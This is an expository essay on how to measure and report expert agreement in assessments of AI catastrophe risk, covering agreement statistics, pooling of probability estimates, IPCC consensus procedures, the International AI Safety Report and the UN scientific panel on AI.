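Surveys often ask people to choose from ordered categories, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales* (Van Der Eijk, 2001) proposed an index, A, for such data. It is +1 if everyone chooses the same category, 0 if the answers are spread evenly over all of them, and −1 if half the answers are at each end.

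To calculate A, one divides the bar chart into horizontal layers in which each category is either filled or empty. A layer with S of the K categories filled scores 1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1), or less if there is a gap between filled categories. A is the average of the layers' scores, weighted by the number of answers in each. The documentation for agrmt, a software package that calculates the index, includes a worked example with 1,000 answers in seven categories, where A is 0.61. One layer in the example has two filled categories with an empty one between them, which lowers its score from 0.83 to 0.47.

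Probabilities have to be sorted into bands before A can score them. The table uses ten equal bands (0–9%, 10–19% and so on) and adds two more panels:

| Panel of twenty | Standard deviation | Bimodality coefficient | Dip | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 1%, ten at 30% | 14.5 points | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Long-tailed panel | 14.5 points | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Nineteen at 1%, one at 30% | 6.3 points | 1.00 | 0.025 | 0.94 |
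| Ten at 1%, ten at 2% | 0.5 points | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The bimodality coefficient gives a panel with one dissenter out of twenty the same score as an evenly split panel. The dip test avoids this error, but it gives camps at 1% and 2% the same score as camps at 1% and 30%. Both measures depend on the shape of the distribution and not on how far apart the camps are.

A gives the most sensible order of these measures, but its values depend heavily on the bands. With the three bands in the first table of this section (below 5%, 5% to 20%, above 20%), the split panel drops from 0.42 to −1, the worst possible score, and the long-tailed panel from 0.73 to 0.45. Whoever chooses the bands can make the same twenty answers look like moderate agreement or total polarisation.

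### The rule that medical panels use

In the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, panels of doctors judge when a treatment is worth giving. Panellists rate the treatment for a particular kind of patient from 1 (inappropriate) to 9 (appropriate). A panel of nine is classed as disagreeing if at least three ratings are between 1 and 3 and at least three are between 7 and 9. Larger panels need more ratings at each end, usually about a third of the total.

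A treatment with a median rating of 7 or more counts as appropriate, unless the panelists disagree with each other. If they do, it counts as uncertain whatever the median. An AI assessment could use the same rule for disagreement, so that an average doesn't hide a split.

The rule was built for recommendations, where the two ends of the scale lead to different actions, and it is harder to apply to probabilities. On a nine-point scale that runs from 0% to 100%, an estimate of 1% becomes a 1 and 30% becomes roughly a 3. All twenty members of the split panel would then be in the bottom third, which counts as no disagreement under the rule. If they instead rated a proposal to restrict the most capable AI systems, the first ten might answer 2 and the others 8, which would count as the maximum disagreement.

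### How much of the spread lies between groups

If the experts already belong to labelled groups, such as safety researchers and other machine-learning researchers, a team can calculate what share of the spread in estimates the labels account for. For each expert, it squares the distance between their group's average and the overall mean, then adds up the results. It divides this sum by the sum of the squared distances between each expert's own estimate and the overall mean.

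In the split panel, the result is 100% if one group gave all the 1% estimates and the other gave all the 30% estimates. It is 0% if each group contains five experts from each peak. The estimates are the same in both cases, so this statistic measures whether a particular label explains the disagreement, and a low figure doesn't mean that the experts agree.

The labels must also come from something other than the estimates. The long-tailed panel doesn't contain two camps, but if a team sorted it by estimate and called the lower ten "optimists" and the upper ten "pessimists", 45% of the variance would lie between the groups. Doing the same to a perfectly even spread, which doesn't contain two camps either, would give 75%.

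### Percentages or log-odds?

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds stretch out the ends of the probability scale. The gap between 1% and 2% and the gap between 30% and 31% are both one percentage point, but the first is many times wider in log-odds.

This stretching can make peaks appear or vanish. Suppose the two camps are still centred on 1% and 30%, but their members no longer agree exactly. About two-thirds of the first camp's estimates are between 0.3% and 3%, and about two-thirds of the second camp's are between 11% and 59%. If each camp's estimates form a bell curve in log-odds, a chart on that scale has two clear peaks. On a percentage chart, the second camp's estimates are spread so thinly that their peak disappears, leaving one peak near zero and a long tail.

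Conversely, a single bell curve in log-odds, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 2, has two peaks on a percentage chart, near 2% and 98%.

The long tail in the AI Impacts surveys therefore doesn't rule out two camps that would be visible in log-odds, and anyone who tests the individual answers should plot them in both percentages and log-odds. Percentages are better for estimating expected deaths, because expected harm is proportional to probability, while log-odds are better for measuring how much evidence separates the camps. The odds at 30% are about 42 times the odds at 1%, so to move from 1% to 30%, an expert would need evidence that is about 42 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

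### Agreement on a word

A team could skip these statistics and simply count how many experts accept the finding. The count depends on the wording, as it did for the hundred invented experts:

| Finding about AI catastrophe by 2100 | Split panel | Long-tailed panel |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" (0–33%) | 20 of 20 accept | 18 of 20 accept |
| "Very unlikely" (0–10%) | 10 of 20 accept | 10 of 20 accept |
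| "Between 5% and 25%" | 0 of 20 accept | 14 of 20 accept |

On "unlikely", the panel with two opposed camps appears to agree more than the panel with one peak, even though the two camps' estimates differ thirtyfold. On "very unlikely", the two panels appear to agree equally. Only the narrow range in the last row distinguishes the panel whose estimates cluster in the middle from the one whose estimates cluster on either side.

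Agreement on a word means even less when the word has no fixed probability range. Morgan reports in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that when senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on such words, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude among the advisers. Two experts who both call a catastrophe "not likely" may therefore have very different probabilities in mind.

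### Should the estimates be pooled?

Pooling combines the experts' probabilities into one number. The simplest method is the mean, which is 15.5% for the split panel. Another is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1/99 for one camp and 30/70 for the other, and the square root of their product is 0.066, or a probability of about 6.2%. Nobody on the panel gave either answer. For the long-tailed panel, the same two methods give 15.5% and 11.4%, and several experts gave answers close to both.

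The choice of method more than doubles the pooled risk for the split panel. The geometric mean also has the weakness that a single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled odds zero, whatever the other experts think.

The case for pooling is that it makes forecasts more accurate. Clemen and Winkler (1999) write that the reason to consult several experts is simply to obtain as much information as possible, and a pooled figure uses all of it. For the mean, part of the gain is guaranteed. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The error of the mean always equals the average expert's error minus the variance of the estimates:

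| | Average expert's error | Error of the mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Catastrophe | 0.735 | 0.714 | 0.021 |

The gain from pooling is the same whether or not a catastrophe occurs, and it grows with the experts' disagreement. A policymaker who must act on one number and doesn't know which camp to trust would do better to use 15.5% than to pick an expert at random. But this gain is only relative to the average expert. One camp will always have a smaller error than the mean, so a reader with good reason to trust one camp gains nothing from pooling.

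Morgan, an engineer who has run many formal surveys of expert judgement on climate change, generally prefers to show the range. He argues that when experts use very different models of how the world works, a combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. The split panel may well be such a case. If the 1% camp thinks AI systems will remain controllable tools and the 30% camp thinks they will pursue goals of their own, neither theory implies a 15.5% chance of catastrophe.

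He also warns against feeding combined estimates into non-linear models, where the output isn't proportional to the input. Suppose an analyst wants the chance that two independent events both happen, each with the probability that the experts give a catastrophe. Squaring the pooled 15.5% gives 2.4%. Squaring each expert's figure and then averaging the results gives 4.5%, nearly twice as much.

Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments*, goes further and treats difficulty in combining opinions as a "warning flag" that analysts should try another kind of policy analysis rather than look for a better formula. In his view, much climate analysis was written as if for a benevolent world dictator who needed one set of figures for a cost-benefit calculation. Real readers have different powers and concerns, and may benefit more from knowing which policies make sense under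 each camp's view.

The two sides partly want the number for different purposes. In a review, McAndrew and colleagues distinguish pooling for accuracy from pooling to produce a distribution that the experts agree represents their collective view. The 15.5% figure can be defended for the first purpose but hardly for the second, since all twenty experts would reject it as their own view. An assessment could publish it as a betting figure if it also showed the split. The assessment would still need a separate agreement rating, because a pooled number doesn't show how far the experts agree.

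### Where to draw the line

A team that has chosen one statistic and one scale still needs cut-offs between low, medium and high agreement, and the mathematics doesn't supply them. The bimodality coefficient's 0.555 cut-off is just the score of a uniform distribution, and the dip test's usual threshold follows the custom of accepting a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm.

Common cut-offs for detecting two peaks can give very different results. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* applied seven measures to 22,283 genes from one study. The dip test found more than one peak in 8 of them, while the bimodality index flagged 1,596 at its recommended cut-off.

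The RAND/UCLA rule has a similar history. Its developers tried stricter and looser definitions of disagreement before they settled on three ratings at each end. Later researchers designed a continuous measure for panels of any size and chose its constants to match the old rule's classifications as closely as possible. The new cut-off is therefore based on the old convention. That is reasonable in medicine, where panels have used the rule for decades and know how it performs, but AI risk assessment has no such record to calibrate against.

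A sensible cut-off also depends on how readers will use the rating. The split panel agrees that the risk is high enough for a government that would act on anything above 0.5%, but it is evenly divided on whether the risk is high enough for one that would act only above 10%.

A team could use the same twenty estimates to justify "high" agreement because everyone accepts "unlikely", "medium" because A is 0.42 with ten bands, or "low" because the dip is at its maximum. The team should therefore settle the wording of the finding, the scale, the statistic and the cut-offs before it sees the estimates.

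## Agreement among the authors of an assessment

A team that has settled its wording, scale and cut-offs still has to decide whose opinions to score. Its own authors are the easiest to survey because they already meet, read the same papers and sign the result. For a chapter on AI catastrophe with twelve authors, "high agreement" would then mean that nearly all twelve accept the finding.

The significance of this agreement depends on how the twelve reached it. In the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the scientists who run each working group choose among the nominees. The authors read the literature, argue over drafts and assign the ratings. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and government representatives then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Opinions can change or go unrecorded at any of these stages.

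Suppose a team drafts the finding "AI catastrophe by 2100 is very unlikely". Before the discussion, each author privately writes down whether they accept it, as the IPCC's guidance advises. Seven of the twelve accept it. During the discussion, a colleague points out a flaw in a paper that two of the other five had relied on, and those two change their minds. The remaining three still think the finding is wrong, but the deadline is close and they can tolerate the wording, so nobody speaks when the chair asks for objections.

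The twelve authors appeared unanimous in the meeting, but they were split seven to five before the discussion and nine to three after it.

### Unanimity, majorities and silence

This finding fails under a unanimity rule, because three of the twelve authors reject it. It passes under a simple majority rule and under a two-thirds rule, which requires eight votes. It also passes if the rule is only that no one objects, because the three stay silent and the chair never learns that they disagree.

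In *Consensus*, a conference paper on the IPCC, Beatty argues that the organisation works by a no-objection rule, under which consensus is more a matter of nobody openly objecting than of all or most members agreeing. Such procedures may have merits, but they don't show how far the members agree, which is what an agreement rating is supposed to report.

Silence is also weak evidence of agreement. If six of the twelve authors reject a finding, and each independently has a 10% chance of saying so in the meeting, the chance that nobody objects is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Even if each has a 25% chance of speaking up, the chance that nobody objects is still 18%.

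IPCC procedures allow formal minority reports on the summaries for policymakers, but *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) says such reports are rare. It also distinguishes the line-by-line agreement between scientists and governments from the consensus that emerges within a chapter team, so "the authors agree" could refer to either.

Discussion also changes what agreement means. De Pryck and Hulme cite the philosopher Steve Fuller's distinction between "accidental" consensus, which people reach independently, and "essential" consensus, which a group reaches by deliberating. The invented team's first count measures accidental consensus. Its judgements are more independent, but two of them rested on a flawed paper. The second count corrects that mistake, though in another team the same shift could have come from deference to a senior colleague. If an assessment kept only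 one of the counts, readers could not tell how much the discussion had changed the level of agreement.

### What consensus has done for the IPCC, and to it

De Pryck and Hulme trace the IPCC's pursuit of consensus to two beliefs. The first is that effective climate policy needs a body of knowledge that governments share. The second is that trained people who apply the same rules of reasoning to the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. On this view, remaining disagreement suggests that the authors have not worked hard enough to reconcile their views or have let their biases influence them.

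The IPCC's first report on the physical science, in 1990, is an example of the second belief in practice. In the foreword, John Houghton acknowledged a minority of opinions that the authors could not accommodate. He then cited the high degree of consensus among authors and reviewers, and concluded that the assessment was an authoritative statement of the international scientific community's views.

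This approach had benefits. For many years, the IPCC's range of 1.5–4.5 °C for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gave the policy debate a common reference point. But an institution that rests its authority on consensus is also easy for opponents to attack. De Pryck and Hulme observe that many critics of the IPCC share its belief that proper science ends in unanimity, so they treat any dissenting position as enough to discredit the whole.

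The best-known complaint about the search for consensus concerns sea level. In AR4, the chapter team discounted new and still uncertain work on how ice sheets move and break up. The climate scientist James Hansen argued that the need for consensus had made the projections troublingly conservative, and blamed "scientific reticence". Oppenheimer and colleagues argued more generally in 2007, in De Pryck and Hulme's summary, that the search for consensus had drawn attention away from the uncertainties, including unlikely but severe outcomes. They thought that governments by then needed a full exploration of those uncertainties more than they needed the IPCC to establish a consensus.

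This objection is even more serious for AI catastrophe, because the whole chapter is about an unlikely and severe outcome. A team looking for wording everyone could accept might well leave out the most contested route to catastrophe, as the sea-level authors left out the ice sheets. An agreement rating could make this worse, because authors who want to report "high" agreement can do so by removing whatever they disagree about.

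Oppenheimer's argument doesn't count against measuring agreement, because a team could keep the contested material and rate agreement on it as low. The problem arises when a team publishes only the findings its members agree on.

### What authors know that survey respondents don't

The best reason to rate the authors' agreement is that they have studied the question. An author has months to read the arguments for catastrophe and the replies to them, and can discount a paper that colleagues have shown to be wrong. A survey respondent may spend a few minutes on the question, and most respondents in Field's survey had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in those arguments.

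Authors are also named, readers can question them, and they have to record their reasons in the chapter. Drouet, Andler and colleagues (2021), in *Expert reports by large multidisciplinary groups*, argue that lay readers can tell whether they understand a report and whether it answers their questions, but usually can't judge its accuracy from the text. They have to infer its accuracy from what they know about its authors. When survey respondents are anonymous, readers have little basis for that inference.

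The advantage shrinks as the assessment grows. Drouet and colleagues describe the IPCC's fifth report as 5,500 pages written by several hundred people, and nobody can evaluate all of that personally. Members of a multidisciplinary team often lack the expertise to check each other's contributions. On an AI chapter, a machine-learning engineer might trust a forecaster's treatment of probabilities, and the forecaster might trust the engineer's account of how training shapes a system's goals. If ten authors accept a finding because they trust the two who understand it, the agreement of all twelve reflects only about two independent judgements.

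De Pryck and Hulme cite an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues in which similarly qualified groups of experts reached quite different conclusions from identical data. Another twelve equally diligent authors might therefore have rated the finding differently.

De Pryck and Hulme take from the philosopher Boaz Miller three conditions for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge. The people who agree should share standards of evidence, they should come from diverse social backgrounds, and different lines of evidence should appear to converge. A team assessing AI risk could meet the condition on social backgrounds with authors from twelve countries and still not share standards of evidence. Some researchers accept a theoretical argument about how goal-directed systems behave as evidence of danger, while others want experiments on real systems. Two authors who differ in this way might both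 choose "very unlikely" without agreeing on anything that supports that rating.

### Twelve authors from two camps

Suppose the field is divided evenly into two camps, and each author votes on the finding with their camp. If an assessment draws twelve authors at random, the chance that ten or more belong to the same camp is about 4% (158 of the 4,096 equally likely sequences of camp membership). Random selection alone will therefore seldom produce a nearly unanimous team from an evenly divided field.

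Nominations are seldom random. People who worry about catastrophe may be more willing to spend two years writing about it, or the nominating governments may mostly know researchers who don't worry about it. If 80% of the nominees come from one camp, the chance that ten or more of twelve authors come from that camp rises to about 56%, even though the field is evenly divided.

| Camps among the nominees | At least 8 of 12 authors from one camp | At least 10 of 12 from one camp |
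|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 39% | 4% |
| 60% / 40% | 50% | 9% |
| 70% / 30% | 73% | 25% |
| 80% / 20% | 93% | 56% |

A majority of ten or more is therefore about fourteen times as likely when the nominees are split 80/20 as when they are split evenly. But the vote can't show why the nominees were unevenly split. The team may represent the field well because 80% of the field belongs to the majority's camp, or the field may be evenly split and one side was better at getting nominated. Readers need separate information about the field and the nominations, which the authors' agreement doesn't provide.

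A larger team is less likely to be lopsided by chance, but it doesn't correct an imbalance in the pool its authors are drawn from. If the pool is split evenly between two camps, the chance that one camp supplies at least two-thirds of a randomly drawn team falls from 39% with 12 authors to about 4% with 40. If the pool is split 80/20, that chance rises from 93% to about 98%, because larger samples tend to match the pool more closely.

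### Dissent in the International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, published that February, with a team of more than thirty and advice from over a hundred experts.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out principles and procedures for the assessment, including its rules on disagreement. The chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the content, "including wording in the final version". The process should include experts "across a breadth of views", which bears on the selection problem, though the chair judges what counts as breadth.

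Countries and international organisations nominate members of a separate Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on the drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus among the panel's members, and if they fail, the chair decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final text may have their views noted "as footnotes or at an appendix". The UK government document gives no such right to the writers, who have no formal way to register an objection to a sentence in their own chapter.

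These procedures applied to the first report and call for a review before any further report. The UK government confirms on the page for its *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that the January 2025 edition followed them. Bengio and colleagues describe several groups of reviewers in their account of how they produced the 2026 edition. The writers incorporated the reviewers' feedback "where appropriate", and the account doesn't mention notes of dissent.

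The 2026 edition's disclaimer goes further. The report "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair" or of any individual writer or adviser. That sensibly protects a large team, but it means readers can't take a sentence in the report as the opinion of all thirty-odd writers, or even of a majority.

Under the 2024 principles, writers should state clearly where experts agree, and explain where and why they disagree. "Experts" here means "the wider expert community", not the people drafting the report. Neither the principles nor the 2026 edition's account of its methods includes a low-to-high scale for either kind of agreement.

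### Dissent in the UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and closer in form to the IPCC. The UN General Assembly founded it through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which provides for forty members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. According to the UN's FAQ on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the General Assembly appointed the forty in February 2026 from a list the Secretary-General recommended.

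The UN General Assembly asked for expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, a balance of regions and genders, and candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. It did not ask for a balance of opinion about AI's risks, so a panel could meet every criterion even if all forty members held similar views on those risks. The actual panel's views may be more varied.

The resolution also does not specify how the panel's forty members should settle a disagreement. The Council on Foreign Relations explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text that left the panel's rules of procedure and working methods undefined.

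The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July, after the panel first met in March. It describes the panel's mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". Its disclaimer calls the content "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom "is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

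This wording covers the whole report, so a finding that thirty-nine members accept and one that twenty-five accept could both appear under it, and readers could not tell which had more support. In describing its process, the panel mentions a three-day meeting and more than sixty virtual ones, but no vote, no threshold for consensus and no scale for rating agreement.

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had smoothed over disagreement it had a mandate to document. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it treats minority positions. They also want it to adopt calibrated language for confidence and uncertainty, which suggests that they found none in use.

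They also suspect that the panel's membership shaped the report's emphasis. They think the report gives more space to catastrophic risk and the most advanced systems than to the everyday harms of existing AI, and that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't show that another panel would have chosen differently, and they clearly have priorities of their own. But their complaint is about method. Unless the panel explains how it chose its topics, readers can't tell whether the choice reflects considered judgement or just who was on the panel.

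The panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC is. The UN states in its FAQ that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so any agreement in the report is among the panel's members, not diplomats.

If the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel reach the same conclusion about loss of control, their agreement will not be fully independent confirmation, because some of the same people work on both. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are members of the panel and senior advisers to the report.

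The panel still has time to write rules. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. According to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

### Ballots, counts, minority statements and mixed teams

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, which predates the panel, has a committee of experts draft the annual report and a separate advisory council review it. The council would aim for consensus but could approve the report, or amend its wording, by a two-thirds majority, and its members could add dissenting footnotes. The Initiative acknowledges that this departs from IPCC practice and defends it on the grounds that the panel would cover a broader range of issues than any traditional scientific body.

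A two-thirds rule would stop one member from blocking a finding, but it wouldn't measure agreement, since votes of 8–4 and 12–0 both pass. The footnotes would also come from the council rather than the drafting committee, much as in the International AI Safety Report. Rating agreement among an assessment's authors requires asking them directly.

An anonymous ballot is the easiest way to do this. In the invented team of twelve, a second private vote after the discussion would have shown the views of the three authors who kept quiet. It would also protect an author who, for example, works for an AI company and doesn't want to be seen calling catastrophe likely. But twelve people who have argued for months may be able to guess who cast which vote, and a ballot doesn't record their reasons. The results also help readers only if the team publishes them.

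Readers learn more from "9 of 12 authors accept this finding" than from "broad consensus", so publishing the count helps. De Pryck and Hulme cite the political scientist David Guston, who argues that a scientific body which hides its disagreements under a "cloak of consensus" is not fully democratic. They add that parliaments and courts keep their authority without unanimity. But a count can seem more precise than it is. Readers may mistake 9 of 12 for a poll of the field, when different nominations could easily have made it 6 or 11.

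Minority statements give the reasons for dissent, which a count of dissenters leaves out. The three dissenters might write that the chapter relies too heavily on the behaviour of today's systems, and a reader could check that claim against the evidence. Some of the scholars whom De Pryck and Hulme discuss think that officially recognised dissent strengthens the authority of science by showing that the procedure was fair. But the IPCC's option is rarely used, which suggests that permission alone is not enough, and De Pryck and Hulme report the argument that an assessment should actively help dissenters to write. Without a count, statements can also mislead readers about how many authors dissent, because one determined author can fill as much space as five.

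None of these three methods changes who is on the team. Changing that would require deliberately recruiting from both camps, for instance six authors from each. This would prevent a ten-to-two split and make a shared assumption more likely to be challenged. But someone would have to decide what the camps are and who belongs to them, which is difficult when most researchers' estimates lie in the middle.

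If a team has six authors from each camp and all of them vote with their camp, the result is six to six whether the field is evenly divided or 95% on one side, so a rating of "low agreement" would not show how divided the field is. Votes are informative when authors break with their camp. If all twelve privately accept a finding despite having been recruited for their differences, luck and biased nominations are much less plausible explanations than they would be for an ordinary team. If they split, their written reasons would be more informative than the count.

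## Agreement in the published literature

An assessment's authors cast votes that partly reflect who nominated them, however they were recruited. Nobody nominates published studies, so a team could instead rate agreement by how far those studies reach the same conclusion. AR4 defined agreement this way, and IPCC authors seem to have kept rating it this way after the IPCC dropped the definition.

Staley and Rehg (2017), in *“Agreement” in the IPCC Confidence measure*, examined how authors used the term in AR5 and found that an agreement rating mostly depends on how far the conclusions of the relevant publications match the finding. The 2011 commentary had described agreement as consensus across the scientific community, but Staley and Rehg knew of no survey of that community in AR5. Neither did Harris (2021), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis on the IPCC's framework. Harris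 quotes their remark that for authors who want to know what scientists accept, "polling the scientists in the relevant community might be more efficient".

A team that infers the community's opinion from the papers it cites has to assume either that the researchers who wrote them are practically everyone competent to judge the finding, or that their acceptance of it represents the best opinion of everyone who is. Staley and Rehg think both assumptions are open to challenge. These assumptions are easier to defend for a specialised question about sea ice than for AI catastrophe, on which machine-learning researchers, philosophers, economists and forecasters all claim some competence.

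### How IPCC authors use the terms

*Confident, likely, or both*, the study of three special reports that followed AR5, includes interviews with fourteen IPCC authors and Bureau members about how they used the terms. Most treated the grid as a table for converting each pair of evidence and agreement terms into a confidence level. For example, "limited evidence, high agreement" would become "medium confidence".

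Two interviewees thought confidence levels differ in kind from evidence and agreement terms, because those terms describe the literature while a confidence level commits the authors to a judgement of their own. One of them paraphrased the weaker commitment of evidence and agreement terms as "there's a lot of literature and it looks pretty good to me".

These two approaches can give very different results when few papers exist. If only three papers address a question and all three reach the same conclusion, "limited evidence, high agreement" describes them accurately. An author who uses the grid as a conversion table would assign that conclusion medium confidence, even though the three papers might share a mistake.

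Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts contributing to IPCC reports in 2018. They asked what confidence level each expert would assign to seven of the grid's nine combinations of evidence and agreement, and more than 200 experts answered for each combination. Confidence rose with both ratings, but slightly more with evidence than with agreement. Agreement made more difference when the evidence was robust. Kause and colleagues suggest that evidence may have counted for more because the guidance has more detail on how to evaluate evidence than on how to evaluate agreement.

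The experts could also decline to assign a confidence level. Most still assigned one when evidence and agreement were mismatched, but 14% declined for "robust evidence, low agreement" and 12% for limited evidence with high agreement, compared with 3% for "robust evidence, high agreement".

People who study the framework also use "agreement" inconsistently. Kause and colleagues write that agreement is greater when the evidence is "well-established in the scientific community". Thorén, Persson and Vareman (2019), who also worked on the survey, described it in an earlier Swedish article as agreement in the literature.

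Readers of an IPCC summary may never see an agreement rating. *Confident, likely, or both* reports that the summary for policymakers of the special report on 1.5 °C of warming contains no terms for evidence and agreement. These terms make up 1.5% of the uncertainty terms in the summary of the land report and 0.5% in the summary of the oceans and ice report, although they are common in the chapters. Interviewees explained that space is short and that governments ask why they should read about things the authors don't know.

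The same could easily happen to a finding on AI catastrophe if a team rated it "limited evidence, low agreement", because the team could then report it with only those two terms.

### Counting the evidence twice

The grid treats evidence and agreement as separate dimensions. Wüthrich (2016), in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, argues that the framework relies on untenable assumptions about combining evidence. Harris argues that no available meaning of "agreement" makes it clearly independent of the evidence rating.

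If agreement means consensus among scientists, robust evidence should produce it, since scientists presumably base their opinions on the evidence. Wüthrich, whom Harris cites on this point, therefore finds "robust evidence, low agreement" odd. Harris is equally puzzled by "limited evidence, high agreement". If the evidence is weak, something else must be producing the consensus, and she thinks this should worry authors rather than make them more confident.

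If agreement instead means that studies reach consistent results, it duplicates consistency, which the IPCC guidance already lists as a property of evidence. A team that follows the guidance would then penalise the same conflict twice. If twenty of thirty good studies of a carbon tax report that emissions fell and ten report no clear effect, the team would lower both its evidence rating, from robust to medium, and its agreement rating, from high to medium, because the results conflict. The finding would move from the corner of the grid where authors should state a confidence level to a cell for which the guidance has no explicit rule.

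A team can't avoid this by using publications only as a sign of what scientists think, because, as Harris points out, the publications from which the team infers consensus are also part of the evidence for the finding.

Counting the evidence twice is easy to overlook in the best-known parts of climate science, where the evidence and the consensus are both strong. Carbon Brief's *Dispelling myths and silently shaping progress* explains that climate scientists agree so widely about the cause of recent warming because they can be sure of the underlying physics. Evidence and agreement would both be rated high, so counting the evidence twice would hardly change the confidence level. On a contested subject, double counting can lower the confidence level or remove it altogether.

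Harris considers fixing this by limiting the evidence rating to the amount of evidence and using the agreement rating for how far scientists think that evidence supports the finding. "A lot of evidence, low agreement" would then make sense, since many studies can conflict. But she rejects this solution because the quality and independence of the studies would be reflected only in a measure of opinion. Readers would learn that scientists were unconvinced, but not what was wrong with the evidence.

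Harris thinks confidence should depend on the evidence alone. Expert judgement would still matter, because somebody has to evaluate the evidence, and experts who look at the same data may explain it differently. She would treat rival explanations as a fact about the evidence. She also accepts, following Wüthrich, that expert judgement might count as evidence where nobody has direct evidence, as with some adjustable settings in climate models.

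AI catastrophe resembles those settings because nobody has observed one. Under Harris's approach, a survey of AI researchers would therefore count as evidence, if it counted at all. If the responses had two peaks, the evidence would be weaker, but the split would not also lower an agreement rating, because the approach has no separate one.

### What consensus can add

Harris's argument works best if an assessment's authors can see all the relevant evidence and weigh it correctly. In practice, they mostly see published work. Researchers at an AI company may know about confidential experiments there, and academics may know about failed replications that nobody wrote up. If a team judges the published evidence to be robust but most specialists still reject the finding, the team has good reason to ask what those specialists know, and a rating of "robust evidence, low agreement" would be a useful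 warning.

Harris could answer that the team should lower its evidence rating instead. But the team can't inspect confidential results, so it can't say what is wrong with the published ones and can only record that people with more information disagree.

Experts who read the same evidence can also compensate for one another's mistakes if they judge it independently. Suppose ten experts assess a finding, and each has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer, whether the finding is true or false. If nine accept it and one rejects it, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of (0.7/0.3)⁸, or almost 880. But if the nine adopted one respected colleague's opinion, there is only one independent judgement on each side, and the odds don't change.

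Skeptical Science, a website about climate science, has a similar condition for what it calls a "knowledge-based consensus". Many independent lines of evidence must point to the same conclusion.

These replies are good reasons to ask experts what they think, but much weaker reasons to count papers. A count of papers leaves out unpublished knowledge, and authors who read, review and cite one another's work before they publish are unlikely to judge independently. The double-counting objection is therefore stronger against agreement in the literature than against a well-run survey.

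Agreement in the literature could still be modestly useful. "Medium evidence" might describe a few studies with matching results or many with conflicting ones, and a separate agreement rating would tell readers which. But the team would have to leave consistency out of the evidence rating, contrary to the IPCC's guidance.

### How researchers count papers

To measure consensus in a literature, researchers usually search a database with fixed terms, discard irrelevant results and read the abstracts. They then sort the papers by whether each one accepts a claim, rejects it or takes no position.

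In 2004, Naomi Oreskes published an influential count of this kind. She analysed 928 abstracts on climate change from 1993 to 2003 and found none that disagreed with the IPCC's consensus position. *Scientific Consensus and Climate Science Skepticism* presents her count as a reply to sceptics who think any dissent among experts is a reason to distrust a consensus. A search for dissenting papers suits that purpose, but finding none is a weaker result than finding that every paper agrees, because a paper about a method of measurement may take no position.

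*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) applied the method to 11,944 abstracts. About two thirds took no position on whether humans are causing global warming. Of those that did, 97.1% agreed that humans are. Kause and colleagues cite this work as an example of an expert survey that could inform an agreement rating, although the 97.1% is a share of abstracts rather than scientists.

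The figure also depends on leaving out abstracts that state no position on the cause of warming. Only about 32% of all 11,944 abstracts endorse human-caused warming. Leaving out the abstracts with no position is reasonable in this case, because a paper on how warming affects a species of beetle doesn't need to argue for a cause that is already settled. But that explanation relies on other evidence that the cause is settled, since the count alone can't show why those abstracts don't mention it.

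Counting conclusions can also make studies appear to disagree when their results are nearly identical. In the carbon-tax example, all thirty studies might have estimated that emissions fell by about 5%. The twenty larger studies, with a margin of error of three percentage points, would report a clear drop, while the ten smaller ones, with a margin of seven points, would report no clear effect because their range includes zero. A count of conclusions would then show a split of twenty to ten.

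Comparing the estimated effects avoids this mistake. Kause and colleagues suggest basing agreement on effect sizes from meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of several studies. Miersch and colleagues would base confidence statements on systematic reviews, and they suggest intermediate steps for subjects without one.

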